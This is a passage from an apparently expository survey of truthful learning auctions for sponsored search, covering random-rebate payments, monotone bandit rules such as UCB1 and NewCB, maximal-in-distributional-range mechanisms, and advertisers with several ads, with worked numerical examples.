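The auctioneer leaves all $n$ bids unchanged with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at least $1 - n\delta$. In a learning auction with $T$ rounds, the lowered bids therefore reduce expected welfare by at most $n\delta T v_{\max}$. With $\delta = 1/T$, this bound is $nv_{\max}$.

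If the rule would find the best outcome for any bids, as VCG does with known CTRs, the random changes lose on average at most a share $\frac{\delta}{2-\delta}$ of the total value, regardless of the number of bidders. The average bid after step 2 is $b\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2-\delta}\right)$, so the truly best outcome keeps on average a share $1 - \frac{\delta}{2-\delta}$ of its value under the altered bids. The rule picks the best outcome for the altered bids, so its choice is worth at least as much under those bids. Since no altered bid exceeds the true one, the chosen outcome is worth at least that much under the true bids too. With $\delta = 0.1$, the loss is at most 5.3%.

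### UCB1 is monotone on average

Babaioff and colleagues thereby reduced designing a truthful learning auction to designing a bandit algorithm in which a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. Bandit researchers had not studied this requirement, and *Monotone multi-armed bandit allocations* (Slivkins, 2011) presented it to them as a new problem.

UCB1 meets the monotonicity requirement on average over clicks. The proof replaces the click realisation with a stack of results for each ad, in which entry $s$ records whether the user clicks the $s$-th time the auctioneer shows that ad. If clicks are independent and each ad's CTR is constant, drawing clicks from the stacks gives the same probabilities as drawing them round by round, so it is enough to show that UCB1 is monotone for every fixed set of stacks.

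Two auctions have the same two ads and differ only in advertiser 1's bid, which is low in one and high in the other. If at some point ad 1 has run equally often in both, then so has ad 2, and the auctioneer has taken the same results from each ad's stack. Ad 2 then has the same score in both auctions, while ad 1's score is at least as high in the high-bid auction. So if ad 1 runs next in the low-bid auction, it also runs next in the high-bid one. Ad 1 therefore never has fewer showings in the high-bid auction, and because its results come from the same stack in both, it gets at least as many clicks there.

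With more than two ads, the proof also requires that advertiser 1's bid not affect the order in which its rivals run relative to one another. This is why Babaioff and colleagues put $\ln T$ into UCB1's margin instead of the logarithm of the current round number. Otherwise, two rivals could swap places just because time had passed while ad 1 was running.

With UCB1 and $\delta = 1/T$, the procedure gives a stochastically truthful auction with regret of order $\sqrt{nT\log T}$, the same as for UCB1 with honest bidders. The random showings of 2009 also achieve this rate, but an advertiser may have to pay up to $(4n)^T$ times its bid, which is about a billion times the bid with two advertisers and ten rounds.

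### UCB1 can fail on a fixed click table

UCB1 is not monotone for every click realisation, because an advertiser who bids more can win a round in which the user would click on neither ad, then lose the next round, in which the user would click on either. This can happen only after the opening rounds, in which UCB1 shows each ad once regardless of bids. Suppose there are two advertisers and four rounds, advertiser 2 bids 0.5, and the highest allowed bid is 1. Both ads get a click in their opening round. In round 3 the user would not click on either ad, and in round 4 the user would click on whichever ad is shown.

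- If advertiser 1 bids 0.6, ad 1 has the higher score and runs in round 3, without a click. Its score falls to $0.3 + 1.18 = 1.48$, while ad 2's is $0.5 + 1.67 = 2.17$. Ad 2 runs in round 4, so ad 1 ends with one click.
- If advertiser 1 bids 0.4, ad 2 runs in round 3 and its score falls. Ad 1 runs in round 4 and ends with two clicks.

On a click table, a higher bid can move an ad into a worse round. Stacks avoid this problem because an ad's next result does not depend on the round in which it runs.

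### NewCB: testing on a fixed calendar

Babaioff and colleagues designed NewCB, a bandit rule that is monotone for every click realisation, to get ex-post truthfulness. It starts with all ads active and drops those that prove inferior.

1. The ads take turns to be the *designated* ad, in a fixed rotation that never changes.
2. If the designated ad is active, the auctioneer shows it and records whether the user clicks.
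3. If the auctioneer has already dropped the designated ad, it shows the first active ad in a fixed order instead, and ignores the click.
4. For each ad, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value per impression: the bid times the observed CTR, minus or plus the bid times the margin $\sqrt{8\ln T/s_i}$, where $s_i$ counts only the ad's designated rounds.
5. It drops an ad as soon as the ad's upper bound is below another active ad's lower bound.

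The bounds can only move towards each other. If a new estimate would widen the interval, the auctioneer keeps the old bound. If the new interval does not overlap the old one, the auctioneer sets both bounds to the midpoint of the old interval. The highest lower bound among active ads therefore never falls.

The calendar fixes the rounds in which the auctioneer tests each ad while the ad is active. Bids affect how long the tests continue, but while the ad is active they don't affect what the auctioneer has learned about its CTR by round $t$. If advertiser 1 raises its bid, both of its bounds rise in proportion and its rivals' bounds stay the same, so ad 1 stays active at least as long as before and its rivals drop out no later than before.

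Suppose ad 1 runs in some round with its lower bid. If it is the designated ad, it is still active with the higher bid and still runs. If it is filling in for a dropped ad, it is the first active ad in the fixed order. Raising its bid adds no active rivals, so it is still first and still runs. A higher bid therefore never causes ad 1 to lose a round.

The regret bound comes from the fact that inferior ads cannot survive for long. With bids scaled so that the highest is 1, after $t$ rounds the auctioneer has tested every active ad about $t/n$ times. Each interval is then at most two margins wide. An inferior ad can survive only if its interval overlaps that of the best ad, so its value per impression is at most four margins below the best:

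$$4\sqrt{\frac{8n\ln T}{t}}.$$

Adding this up over all $T$ rounds gives a regret of order $\sqrt{nT\log T}$. If the best ad is ahead of the runner-up by $g$ times the highest value per click, only the best ad remains after order $n\log T/g^2$ rounds, and the regret is of order $(n/g)\log T$.

When clicks are rare, these rates become an advantage only after many rounds. In the example with bids of 1.00 and 1.50, CTRs of 10% and 5%, and a highest allowed bid of 1.50, the auctioneer needs about 1.1 million tests of each ad before it can drop ad 2. In an auction of a million rounds, it therefore alternates between the ads throughout and loses about 12,500 of a possible 100,000. Testing first and selling afterwards loses only about 380. NewCB catches up with that method at around a billion rounds. Tighter margins would help, since the constant 8 was chosen to simplify the proof.

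### Missing information causes the 2009 bound

NewCB makes no random draws and is monotone for every click realisation. An auctioneer who could see the whole click table could therefore compute truthful payments for it. But it is not exploration-separated, because bids determine how long each ad stays in the tests, and clicks in those tests can affect later rounds. By the 2009 theorem, no deterministic payment rule that uses only observed clicks can make it truthful.

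NewCB is a monotone rule that learns quickly, so monotonicity alone does not explain the 2009 regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$. The other possible cause is that the auctioneer lacks the clicks it needs to compute the payments. When the auctioneer lowers bids at random with $\delta = 1/T$, NewCB becomes an ex-post truthful mechanism with regret of order $\sqrt{nT\log T}$.

The 2009 bound allows bids of any size, while NewCB needs to know the highest allowed bid in advance, so the two results are not directly comparable. For two advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues remove this difference by dividing both bids by the larger one. The rule stays monotone because if the higher bidder raises its bid, its own scaled bid stays at 1 and its rival's falls, so the rival cannot gain clicks. With two advertisers and bids of any size, deterministic ex-post truthful mechanisms cannot achieve regret below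 order $T^{2/3}$, while a randomised one achieves order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Random draws help when the CTRs must be learned because they let the auctioneer occasionally observe the outcome of a bid that nobody submitted. If the auctioneer knew the CTRs, random draws could not improve welfare, because VCG is deterministic and already achieves the maximum.

Babaioff and colleagues left open the case where an adversary chooses the click table in advance, instead of each ad having a constant CTR. Ordinary bandit algorithms still achieve regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$ in this case, but the best ex-post truthful mechanism known as of 2015 had regret of order $n^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

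### The size of the rebates

If the auctioneer lowers an advertiser's bid, the advertiser can receive up to $1/\delta - 1$ times the reported value of its clicks, which is 999,999 times with a million rounds and $\delta = 1/T$. If ad 1 in the example runs throughout and gets 100,000 clicks at a bid of 1.00, the auctioneer would owe about 100 billion if it had lowered that bid only slightly. The VCG revenue from the whole auction would be 75,000. The probability that the auctioneer lowers the bid is one in a million.

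A larger $\delta$ also preserves the order of the regret. The extra loss of up to $n\delta Tv_{\max}$ equals $v_{\max}\sqrt{nT\ln T}$ when $\delta = \sqrt{\ln T/(nT)}$. For two ads and a million rounds, this $\delta$ is 0.26%, and the largest rebate is about 380 times the reported value. This choice rules out the much lower regret that is possible when one ad is clearly the best.

The auctioneer can spread its risk over many independent auctions. In the threshold example, a single payment averages 0.96 with a standard deviation of 4.2, but the average over 10,000 auctions has a standard error of 0.04. If $\delta$ were one in a million, the auctioneer would need many millions of auctions for the rebates to average out.

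### Why a general method needs such rebates

In *Single-Call Mechanisms*, Wilkens and Sivan (2010) asked whether another way of altering the bids could do better. They considered every method that runs the allocation rule once and makes any bounded monotone rule truthful on average. Each must charge the bid times the clicks times a coefficient, and the probabilities with which it alters bids completely determine that coefficient.

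A case with one bidder shows why the rebate has to be large. Suppose the rule gives the bidder one click whatever it bids. Its average payment must then be zero. When the auctioneer keeps the bid, the coefficient is 1, so the bidder pays $b$. This happens with probability $1-\delta$. To bring the average to zero, the rebate in the remaining cases must average

$$\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,b = \left(\frac{1}{\delta}-1\right)b.$$

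If a method's rebates are sometimes smaller than this, they must be larger at other times. Babaioff and colleagues' method always pays exactly this amount, which minimises both the largest rebate and the variance of the payments. When payments are measured as multiples of the reported value, their variance is also $1/\delta - 1$.

Wilkens and Sivan proved that the method is optimal for any number of bidders as long as the probability of altering no bid, $(1-\delta)^n$, is above $1/e$, or about 37%. The result holds whether one limits the probability of altering bids, the loss of welfare or the loss of revenue.

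Their theorem concerns the worst case over all monotone rules, so a method designed for one particular rule might do better. A mechanism might also avoid large rebates without starting from an existing rule. Babaioff and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that the trade-off is optimal for bandit auctions too. They also asked how much welfare an auctioneer must give up if it may never pay advertisers.

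### Advertisers who dislike risk

An honest advertiser cannot lose money under this method, because it never pays more than its bid for a click. But when the auctioneer leaves its bid unchanged, the advertiser pays what its clicks are worth and makes no profit, so all of its expected profit comes from the rebates.

In the threshold example, a bidder with a value of 2 who bids honestly makes a profit of 20 with probability 4.6% and nothing otherwise. If it knows the threshold and bids 1.10 instead, it makes a profit of 0.90 with probability 90%, 11.90 with probability 0.8%, and nothing otherwise. Its average profit falls only from 0.928 to 0.908, so a bidder with even a moderate dislike of risk would choose the lower bid.

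A smaller $\delta$ makes underbidding more tempting. If $\delta$ is one in a million, bidding 1.10 reduces the average profit by only about 0.0000002 but gives an almost certain profit of 0.90. A bidder who ignores one-in-a-million chances would treat this as an auction in which the winner pays its own bid, and would bid as low as it thought it could and still win.

The randomised version thus no longer guarantees that honest bidding is optimal whatever an advertiser's attitude to risk. That guarantee was one reason Babaioff and colleagues preferred ex-post truthfulness in 2008.

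### Ad slots with unknown multipliers

Missing clicks can make payments untruthful even in a single auction with no learning. Wilkens and Sivan give an example with two slots, where any ad has a CTR of 0.10 in the top slot and 0.09 in the lower one. Advertiser 1 bids its true value of 1.10 and advertiser 2 bids 1. The auctioneer overestimates the top slot's CTR as 0.11 but still puts the ads in the best order.

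The auctioneer uses its estimates to charge advertiser 1 a VCG price of $(0.11 - 0.09)\times 1/0.11 = 0.18$ per click, when the correct price is 0.10. Advertiser 1's expected profit per impression is $0.10 \times (1.10 - 0.18) = 0.092$. If advertiser 1 bids zero, it gets the lower slot for free and earns $0.09 \times 1.10 = 0.099$. The auctioneer cannot correct the price by counting clicks, because it would need to know what the same user would have done if ad 1 had been in the lower slot.

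When the auctioneer lowers bids at random, ad 1 sometimes appears in the lower slot, and its clicks there enter the average payment. With $\delta = 0.1$, and again leaving advertiser 2's bid unaltered, advertiser 1 earns an average of 0.0999 per impression by bidding honestly and 0.099 by bidding zero. The auctioneer's estimates still determine the order of the ads, but errors in them no longer give advertisers a reason to bid dishonestly. Wilkens and Sivan showed that this works when each CTR is an ad factor times a slot factor and the auctioneer ranks the slots correctly.

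Learning both factors at once is harder. *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* gives a mechanism for this case that is truthful on average and whose revenue loss grows as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ex-post truthful mechanisms again lose revenue in proportion to $T$. In 2014 it was not known whether a mechanism that is truthful on average could lose less.

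### Packets in a shared router

Shnayder, Hoon and colleagues applied the method to mobile data in *Truthful Prioritization Schemes for Spectrum Sharing*. A phone owner with spare data sells access to people nearby, who bid an amount per packet. The phone forwards the highest bidder's packets first. An older scheme by Hal Varian and Jeffrey MacKie-Mason charged the sender of each forwarded packet the value of the most valuable packet dropped while the forwarded packet was in the queue.

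Suppose the phone can forward one packet per second. Buyer 1 values each packet at \$3 and sends one every second. Buyer 2 has a single packet worth \$2 and resends it until it gets through. Under the older scheme, an honest buyer 1 pays \$2 every second, as if it were blocking a new packet each time, and makes a profit of \$10 over ten seconds. If it bids less than \$2, buyer 2's packet goes first, and buyer 1 then sends nine packets for free and makes a profit of \$27.

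Buyer 1's priority costs buyer 2 only \$2 in total, but the phone cannot determine that buyer 2 has nothing more to send. When bids are randomly lowered with $\delta = 0.2$, buyer 1 pays about \$1.74 in total on average, and its expected profit from bidding honestly is \$27.83.

The phone cannot work out what would have happened under other bids by logging when buyers' packets arrive and replaying the log, because the arrivals depend on what the phone does. People react to a slow connection by sending less or giving up, and no log records what they would have sent over a faster one.

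The method still needs a monotone rule, and whether forwarding the highest bidder's data first is monotone depends on how buyers behave. In *Truthful Prioritization for Dynamic Bandwidth Sharing*, Shnayder, Kawadia and colleagues (2014) proved that it is monotone if getting more data through early never reduces a buyer's total use later. This condition covers a buyer who leaves if they have received too little service by a fixed time, but not one who gives up after 30 seconds without a connection. They also built a prototype in the Linux kernel.

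Random rebates give the seller, a phone owner, a reason to cheat. Sellers earn more by skipping the random step, or by withholding packets from buyers whose bids they have lowered, because they owe those buyers a rebate on every packet. In Shnayder and colleagues' design, a trusted central server therefore makes the random draws and handles the money. It pays each seller the altered bids for the packets forwarded, and covers the rebates with a tax on sellers' revenue. The server randomly splits the sellers into two groups and uses each group's accounts to set the other group's tax rate, so no seller can influence its own rate.

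Pooling also spreads the risk. In a simulation of 200 sellers with $\delta = 0.2$, revenue without pooling ranged from a loss of 10,000 to a gain of almost 45,000 under similar conditions. With pooling, the revenue of sellers in the same conditions varied by less than 10,000.

The simulations also tested what happens when buyers can change their bids often. One buyer valued packets at 5 and faced a rival who valued them at 4 and whose demand changed every ten seconds. When bids lasted only briefly, the buyer gained by bidding 0.75 below its value. With longer bidding periods of up to 225 seconds, honest bidding was better. The rebate for a period reflects only what a lower bid would have changed within that period, so it excludes any effect on the rival's demand in later periods.

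## Maximal-in-distributional-range rules, 2009 to 2013

VCG payments make honest bidding optimal only if the auctioneer finds the exact best outcome, but the auctioneer can choose which outcomes to consider. Under a *maximal-in-range* rule, the auctioneer fixes a set of outcomes before seeing any bids, always picks the one with the highest total reported value, and computes the VCG charges within that set. Honest bidding is still optimal because the proof doesn't require the set to contain every possible outcome.

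The set can also consist of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The auctioneer then picks the lottery with the highest expected total value and draws the outcome from it. In *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009) named these rules *maximal-in-distributional-range*, or MIDR, and noted that Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy had already used such rules without naming them.

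Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of lotteries and $D^*$ the one the auctioneer picks. Bidder $i$'s expected profit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D^*}\Big[v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j\Big] - \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} b_j\Big].$$

As in the original VCG proof, the bidder cannot influence the last term, and an honest report maximises the first. The argument fails if the set of lotteries depends on the bids or if the auctioneer chooses a suboptimal lottery from it. Wilkens and Sivan point out that, apart from versions that give bidders fixed weights, MIDR rules are the only ones that VCG payments make truthful.

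### Four items and two bidders

Suppose the auctioneer has four identical items. If it splits them into even-sized bundles, it always hands them over. If it splits them into odd-sized bundles, it hands them over with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps all four.

| Items for bidders 1 and 2 | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Probability of handing over | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
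| 4 and 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 and 1 | 11 | 5 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The auctioneer picks the lottery that gives three items to bidder 1 and one to bidder 2. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get all four items, which it values at 8. With bidder 1 present, bidder 2's expected value is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so bidder 1 pays the difference, 3.5, on average. The auctioneer can collect this by charging 3.89 only when it hands over the items. Bidder 1's expected profit is $9.9 - 3.5 = 6.4$.

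If bidder 1 exaggerated its value for four items to 20, it would get all four and pay 8, for a profit of 4. An even split would also give it a profit of 4, and the remaining two rows would give it less.

The random step reduces welfare from 16 to 14.4. With four items this loss is unnecessary, because the auctioneer can check five splits by hand. The step is meant to make the best lottery easier to find in much larger auctions.

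### Auctions that are hard to compute

Finding the exact best split takes too long when there are many bidders and a very large number of identical items. Dobzinski and Dughmi wanted an auction whose running time grows with the number of digits in $m$, the number of items, rather than with $m$ itself. Their auctioneer hands over a split with slightly higher probability if it is "rounder", meaning that every bidder's number of items is a multiple of a higher power of two.

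Suppose a bidder holds far more items than it needs to come within 1% of its current value. The auctioneer could take back the surplus and use it to round up the number of items other bidders get. Total value would drop by at most about 1%, but the rounder split might raise the probability of handing over the items by 2%, in which case the original lottery was not the best one. In the best lottery, every bidder's number of items is close to a point where its value has just risen by another 1%, so the auctioneer needs to check only those points.

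This gives an auction that is truthful on average and achieves any chosen share below 100% of the best possible welfare. The running time grows only polynomially as the share approaches 100%. Maximal-in-range rules without lotteries cannot guarantee more than half of that welfare in polynomial time. For a slightly restricted version of the problem, Dobzinski and Dughmi also proved that no fast mechanism can guarantee much more than half if honesty must be optimal for every outcome of the auctioneer's random draws.

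*From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2011) extended the approach to auctions of different items, where bidders value bundles. Many algorithms for this problem find the best division as if items were divisible, then assign whole items at random with probabilities based on that division. This usually breaks truthfulness, because the division that looks best beforehand may not give the best lottery. The paper's mechanism instead searches for the division whose random assignment has the highest expected value. For a broad class of valuations with diminishing returns, it guarantees $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best welfare. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can do better, even if all bidders are honest.

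The approach has limits. *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dughmi and Vondrák, 2011) considers all valuations in which an extra item is worth less the more a bidder already has. Suppose the auctioneer can ask only for the values of particular bundles. If bidders are honest, it can guarantee 63% of the maximum total value. A fast mechanism that is truthful on average can guarantee at most a share of $m^{-\gamma}$, for some constant $\gamma > 0$, which shrinks towards zero as the number of items $m$ grows.

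### What goes wrong with unknown click-through rates

The difficulty in all these auctions is computational. Bidders can state what any bundle is worth to them, so the auctioneer can evaluate any lottery before choosing one.

In a learning auction, what matters about a lottery is how often it shows each ad. Suppose there are $m$ ads and a lottery shows ad $j$ an average of $a_j$ times. Its expected welfare is

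$$\sum_{j=1}^m a_j b_j \mu_j,$$

which depends on the CTRs. Both obstacles to ordinary VCG therefore return, even if the set contains just two plans, "always ad 1" and "always ad 2". Such a small set makes the computation trivial, but the auctioneer still cannot tell which plan is better. It cannot compute the payments either, since showing ad 1 throughout yields no data on ad 2's CTR.

### Repairing the payments by leaving bidders out

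The random-rebate method of 2010 computes payments by lowering bids at random. Wilkens and Sivan designed a counterpart for MIDR rules. VCG charges depend only on the others' welfare with and without a bidder, so the auctioneer does not need to try out intermediate bids. It can simply leave bidders out at random:

1. The auctioneer drops each bidder independently with probability $\delta$.
2. It runs the MIDR rule once for the remaining bidders.
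3. Each bidder it kept receives the total value of the outcome to the others.
4. Each bidder it dropped pays $\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$ times the total value of the outcome to the others.

Bidder $i$'s average payment is therefore $1-\delta$ times the amount by which including $i$ lowers the others' average welfare. This is the VCG charge for a rule that includes bidder $i$ with probability $1-\delta$. Each bidder's charge must also be right in runs that leave out some of the others, so every subset of bidders must have some chance of being the one that remains. Dropping bidders independently is one way to ensure this.

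In the earlier example, the bids are 1.00 and 1.50 and the CTRs are 10% and 5%. Suppose that $\delta = 0.1$ and that someone has told the auctioneer that ad 1 is better.

| Bidders kept | Probability | Ad shown | Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | Ad 1 | Pays nothing | Receives 1.00 per click on ad 1 |
| Only 1 | 0.09 | Ad 1 | Pays nothing | Pays 9.00 per click on ad 1 |
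| Only 2 | 0.09 | Ad 2 | Pays 13.50 per click on ad 2 | Pays nothing |
| Neither | 0.01 | None | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

Advertiser 1 pays an average of $0.09 \times 13.50 \times 0.05 = 0.061$ per impression. That is 81% of the usual VCG charge of 0.075, because the auctioneer keeps both bidders 81% of the time. Advertiser 2's payments average zero, as they should, because its presence does not reduce the value the others receive.

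If no bidder has a negative value for any outcome, the method loses at most a share $\delta$ of welfare. Wilkens and Sivan proved that, among all ways of leaving bidders out with this welfare guarantee, it minimizes both the largest payment and the variance of payments, measured relative to the value of the outcome. Even so, over a million rounds, advertiser 2 has a 9% chance of being billed about 900,000 in an auction that never showed its ad. Under the random-rebate method, an advertiser never pays more than its bid for each of its own clicks.

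### Why this does not repair the choice

The reduction needs a rule that already picks the best lottery. When an ad's value and CTR both depend on its slot, Wilkens and Sivan assume an oracle that returns the best assignment of ads to slots for any group of bidders.

Without such an oracle, the payments can give advertisers a reason to lie. Suppose the auctioneer relies on the wrong estimates from the 2009 example, 8% for ad 1 and 6% for ad 2. When it keeps both bidders, it compares scores of 0.08 and 0.09 and shows ad 2. If advertiser 1 bids honestly, it makes an average profit of 0.009 per impression. If it bids 1.20 instead, its score rises to 0.096 and the auctioneer shows ad 1 whenever it keeps advertiser 1. Its average profit is then 0.029.

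The payments use actual clicks, so advertiser 1 gains by steering the auctioneer to the outcome that is truly best. The 2009 auction with frozen estimates had the same errors but remained truthful because it used the same estimates to choose the outcome and to set the price.

### A fixed set cannot take account of clicks

Babaioff and colleagues showed in 2013 that an auctioneer that learns during the auction cannot, in any useful way, pick the best lottery on average if the set of lotteries does not depend on the CTRs.

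This matters little when each advertiser has one ad, because UCB1 is monotone on average and the random-rebate method can supply its payments. But an advertiser with several ads has several private values, so monotonicity in a single bid no longer guarantees that truthful payments exist. Dughmi and colleagues described MIDR as the only known general approach to designing truthful randomised mechanisms.

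Let $W(\mu)$ be a rule's expected welfare at some fixed bids, as a function of the CTRs $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m)$. Suppose the rule is MIDR on average over the clicks, with a set $\mathcal{F}$ that depends on neither the bids nor the CTRs. Then for all CTRs

$$W(\mu) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{j} a_j b_j \mu_j.$$

**Welfare is a polynomial.** Whatever rule the auctioneer uses, a run of the auction is a sequence of $T$ showings, each with or without a click. The probability of a particular sequence is a product of the auctioneer's own random choices, which it makes without knowing the CTRs, and one factor per round, either $\mu_j$ or $1-\mu_j$. Expected welfare adds up these probabilities, each multiplied by the value of the clicks in the sequence. It is therefore a polynomial in the CTRs of degree at most $T$. For example, if the auctioneer shows ad 1 in round 1, keeps it after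 a click and otherwise switches to ad 2, the welfare over two rounds is

$$b_1\mu_1 + \mu_1\, b_1\mu_1 + (1-\mu_1)\, b_2\mu_2.$$

**Welfare scales with the CTRs.** If every CTR is multiplied by a fraction $z$, the value of each lottery in $\mathcal{F}$, including the best one, is also multiplied by $z$, so $W(z\mu) = zW(\mu)$. The two-round rule above violates this condition because it contains products of CTRs.

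**So welfare is linear.** Group the terms of the polynomial by degree, and write $W_k$ for the terms of degree $k$. Multiplying all CTRs by $z$ multiplies $W_k$ by $z^k$, so

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} z^k W_k(\mu) = z \sum_{k=0}^{T} W_k(\mu) \qquad \text{for every } z \in [0,1].$$

Two polynomials in $z$ that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. Every $W_k$ except $W_1$ must therefore be zero, which leaves $W(\mu) = \sum_j \gamma_j \mu_j$ for some numbers $\gamma_j$ that do not depend on the CTRs.

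**The rule does no better than one that ignores clicks.** Suppose all bids are positive and define $a_j = \gamma_j/b_j$. If only ad $j$ ever gets clicks, welfare cannot be negative, so $a_j \geq 0$. Now let $B$ be the lowest bid and set each CTR to $\mu_j = B/b_j$, so that every ad is worth $B$ per impression. Welfare is then $B\sum_j a_j$, and it cannot exceed $BT$, so the $a_j$ add up to at most $T$. An auctioneer could therefore get the same expected welfare by showing ad $j$ with probability $a_j/T$ in every round, regardless of clicks.

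The $m$ numbers $a_j$ add up to at most $T$, so at least one of them is at most $T/m$. If users click only on that ad, the rule earns at most $1/m$ of what always showing it would earn. Picking an ad at random in every round guarantees the same share, so the set of lotteries gives no better worst-case guarantee.

### Two ads and a kink

With the set "always ad 1 or always ad 2", the MIDR condition requires expected welfare of

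$$T \max(b_1\mu_1,\; b_2\mu_2).$$

When both bids are 1 and ad 2's CTR is fixed at 5%, the required welfare is $0.05\,T$ as long as ad 1's CTR is at most 5%, and above that it rises in proportion to ad 1's CTR. This function is not a polynomial in ad 1's CTR, because a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere.

UCB1's expected welfare is also a polynomial, with a degree of up to a million in a million-round auction. Such a polynomial can approximate the kink closely without matching it, and the gap is UCB1's regret. MIDR allows no gap, so the theorem excludes even rules that come very close to the best plan.

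### Sets that vary with the CTRs

The definition of MIDR allows the set of lotteries to depend on the CTRs, but not on the bids. The auctioneer does not have to know this set, because it can arise from how the rule responds to clicks. For example, the two-round rule above ignores the bids and shows ad 1 an average of $1+\mu_1$ times and ad 2 an average of $1-\mu_1$ times. Its set contains a single lottery, which changes with ad 1's CTR. The rule is therefore MIDR and also learns from clicks.

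Giving the auctioneer a choice brings back the old problem. Suppose it could also use the mirror-image rule, which starts with ad 2. The difference in expected welfare between the two rules is

$$(\mu_1 + \mu_2)(b_1\mu_1 - b_2\mu_2),$$

so the auctioneer would again have to know which ad is worth more per impression. The best of the two has a kink where the ads are equally valuable, and no rule can achieve it exactly for all CTRs.

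This rules out one pair of plans, but the 2013 theorem does not exclude other sets that vary with the CTRs. Babaioff and colleagues conjectured that, when advertisers have several ads, any truthful rule that is non-trivial in some sense must have a range of possible allocations that depends on the CTRs, whether or not the rule is MIDR. They proved this only for MIDR rules. Their rule for such advertisers, ALL, has a range that varies with the CTRs, but it is not MIDR because doubling every bid does not double its expected welfare.

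## 2013: advertisers with several ads

Random rebates solve the payment problem for an advertiser with a single value per click. But many advertisers have several ads and may value clicks on them differently. A shoe shop might value a click on its boots ad at 1.00 and a click on its sandals ad at 0.60.

Babaioff and colleagues extended the learning auction to advertisers with several ads in 2013. There are $m$ ads in total, and the auctioneer knows which advertiser owns each one. Before round 1, every advertiser bids an amount per click for each of its ads. In each round the auctioneer shows one ad or none.

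Each ad is still one arm of a bandit, so the learning problem is the same as before, and UCB1 would still do well if all bids were honest. But an advertiser can now misstate how its own ads compare with each other, which makes truthful rules much harder to find.

### A test that ranks the shop's ads wrongly

Suppose the shoe shop is the only advertiser, and both of its ads have a true CTR of 3%. The auctioneer tests each ad 100 times. By chance, boots get 2 clicks and sandals get 4. For the next 1,000 rounds, the auctioneer shows the ad whose bid times test clicks is higher. Either ad would get about 30 clicks in those rounds.

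This rule is monotone in each bid separately, since raising the bid for boots can only switch the choice to boots. Yet no payments make it truthful. Compare two possible sets of values:

| Values (boots, sandals) | Scores | Ad shown | Value of 30 clicks on boots | Value of 30 clicks on sandals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.60 | 2.00, 2.40 | Sandals | 30 | 18 |
| 0.20, 0.09 | 0.40, 0.36 | Boots | 6 | 2.70 |

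A shop with the first set of values would rather have boots, which it can get by bidding 0.20 and 0.09. To prevent this, the auctioneer must charge at least 12 more for that bid than for the honest one. A shop with the second set of values gets boots by bidding honestly, but it will bid 1.00 and 0.60 instead if boots cost more than 3.30 extra. The extra charge for boots cannot be both at least 12 and at most 3.30, so no prices make both shops bid honestly.

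The rule switches from boots to sandals when the sandals bid exceeds half the boots bid, because sandals got twice as many test clicks. The shop prefers sandals only when it values a sandals click more than a boots click, because the true CTRs are equal. Averaging over possible test results does not remove this conflict. Bids just on either side of one switching point lead to different choices only under test results with that switching point, so the other results cannot offset the conflict.

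Wrong estimates did no such damage in the 2009 auctions with one ad per advertiser, because an advertiser could only accept or decline clicks on its ad at a price per click it could not influence.

### Weak and cycle monotonicity

With one ad, the condition for truthful payments came from adding two inequalities, one for each of two possible values. The same step works with several ads. Fix the rivals' bids, and let $C(x)$ be the list of average clicks on the advertiser's ads when it bids the list $x$. The reported value of those clicks is $x \cdot C(x)$, the sum of bid times clicks over its ads. For any two lists $x$ and $y$, truthfulness then requires

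$$(y - x)\cdot\big(C(y) - C(x)\big) \geq 0.$$

This is *weak monotonicity*. In the shoe example, the left side is $-0.80 \times 30 + 0.51 \times 30 = -8.70$, which is 3.30 minus 12.

For a single ad, weak monotonicity is ordinary monotonicity and guarantees that truthful payments exist. With several ads, it may not be enough. Suppose that, for bids between 0 and 1, a rule delivers on average $10b_2$ clicks on ad 1 and $10(1-b_1)$ on ad 2. The expression above is zero for every pair of bid lists, so the rule is weakly monotone. Three possible lists of values show why this does not guarantee truthful payments.

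| Bids | Clicks on ad 1 | Clicks on ad 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 10 |

An advertiser with values (0, 0) must not gain by bidding (1, 0), so bidding (1, 0) must cost at least as much as bidding (0, 0). An advertiser with values (1, 0) would get clicks worth 10 by bidding (0, 1), so (0, 1) must cost at least 10 more than (1, 0). An advertiser with values (0, 1) would keep its 10 clicks on ad 2 by bidding (0, 0), so (0, 1) can cost no more than (0, 0). No prices meet all three conditions, because the first two require (0, 1) to cost at least 10 more than (0, 0).

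*Cycle monotonicity* excludes such loops of any length. For every finite list of possible bids $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_k$, with $x_{-1}$ standing for $x_k$, it requires

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} (x_j - x_{j-1})\cdot C(x_j) \geq 0.$$

The inequality is necessary because an advertiser with values $x_{j-1}$ must not gain by bidding $x_j$, and adding these requirements around the loop cancels the payments. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that the condition is also sufficient, so truthful payments exist if and only if the rule is cycle-monotone. Michael Saks and Lan Yu showed in 2005 that weak monotonicity is enough when there are finitely many outcomes and the possible values form a convex set. Average clicks can take infinitely many values, so their result does not apply here in general.

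### Scaling the whole bid

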